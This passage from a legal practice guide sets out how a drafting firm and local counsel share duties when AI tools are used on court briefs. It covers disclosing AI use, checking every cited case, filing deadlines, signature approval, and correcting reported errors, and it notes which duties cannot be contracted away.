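| Stage | Firm that drafts | Firm that files |
|---|---|---|
| Outline or draft | Marks what came from AI, names the tool and lists the cases that someone has read | Asks for this information if it is missing |
| Checking | Sends every case with a table of supporting passages | Reads every case and looks for local decisions that the draft omits |
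| Deadline | Sends the complete draft at least 48 hours ahead | Says promptly if it needs more time, so that the firms can ask for an extension |
| Late changes | Marks every new or altered citation | Checks those citations before filing |
| Signatures | Gets each person's written approval of the final text before adding a name | Keeps its login to itself |
| A reported error | Rechecks the whole brief, including citations nobody has questioned | Tells the court and the client what both firms have found |

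The information in the first row may also help local counsel comply with court rules. In *Standing Order 26-01*, Broomes (2026) confirmed that the Kansas court can require a sworn statement that names the AI tool, identifies the passages it generated and certifies that the filer personally verified each authority. Local counsel could not truthfully sign such a statement unless the drafting firm had told her about its use of AI.

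The firms can also agree which of them will pay for a mistake. After *Lacey*, for example, one firm could have reimbursed the other for its share of the $31,100. But the agreement would not have bound State Farm, and no contract could have overridden Kearney's order that Anderson pay from her own funds.

The agreement cannot transfer some duties. Each signer must make a reasonable inquiry into the law, which under *Park* means reading the cases. Every lawyer in the case must be honest with the court and correct any false statement of law she has made to it. Each firm must supervise its own people and contractors, and still owes the client competence and confidentiality even if the other firm handles all the client's calls.

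Local counsel can insist on these terms even though her role is small. In Kansas, the visiting lawyers cannot file a brief without her. If the cases arrive too late for her to read, she can refuse to file until she has read them or the court has given the firms more time.
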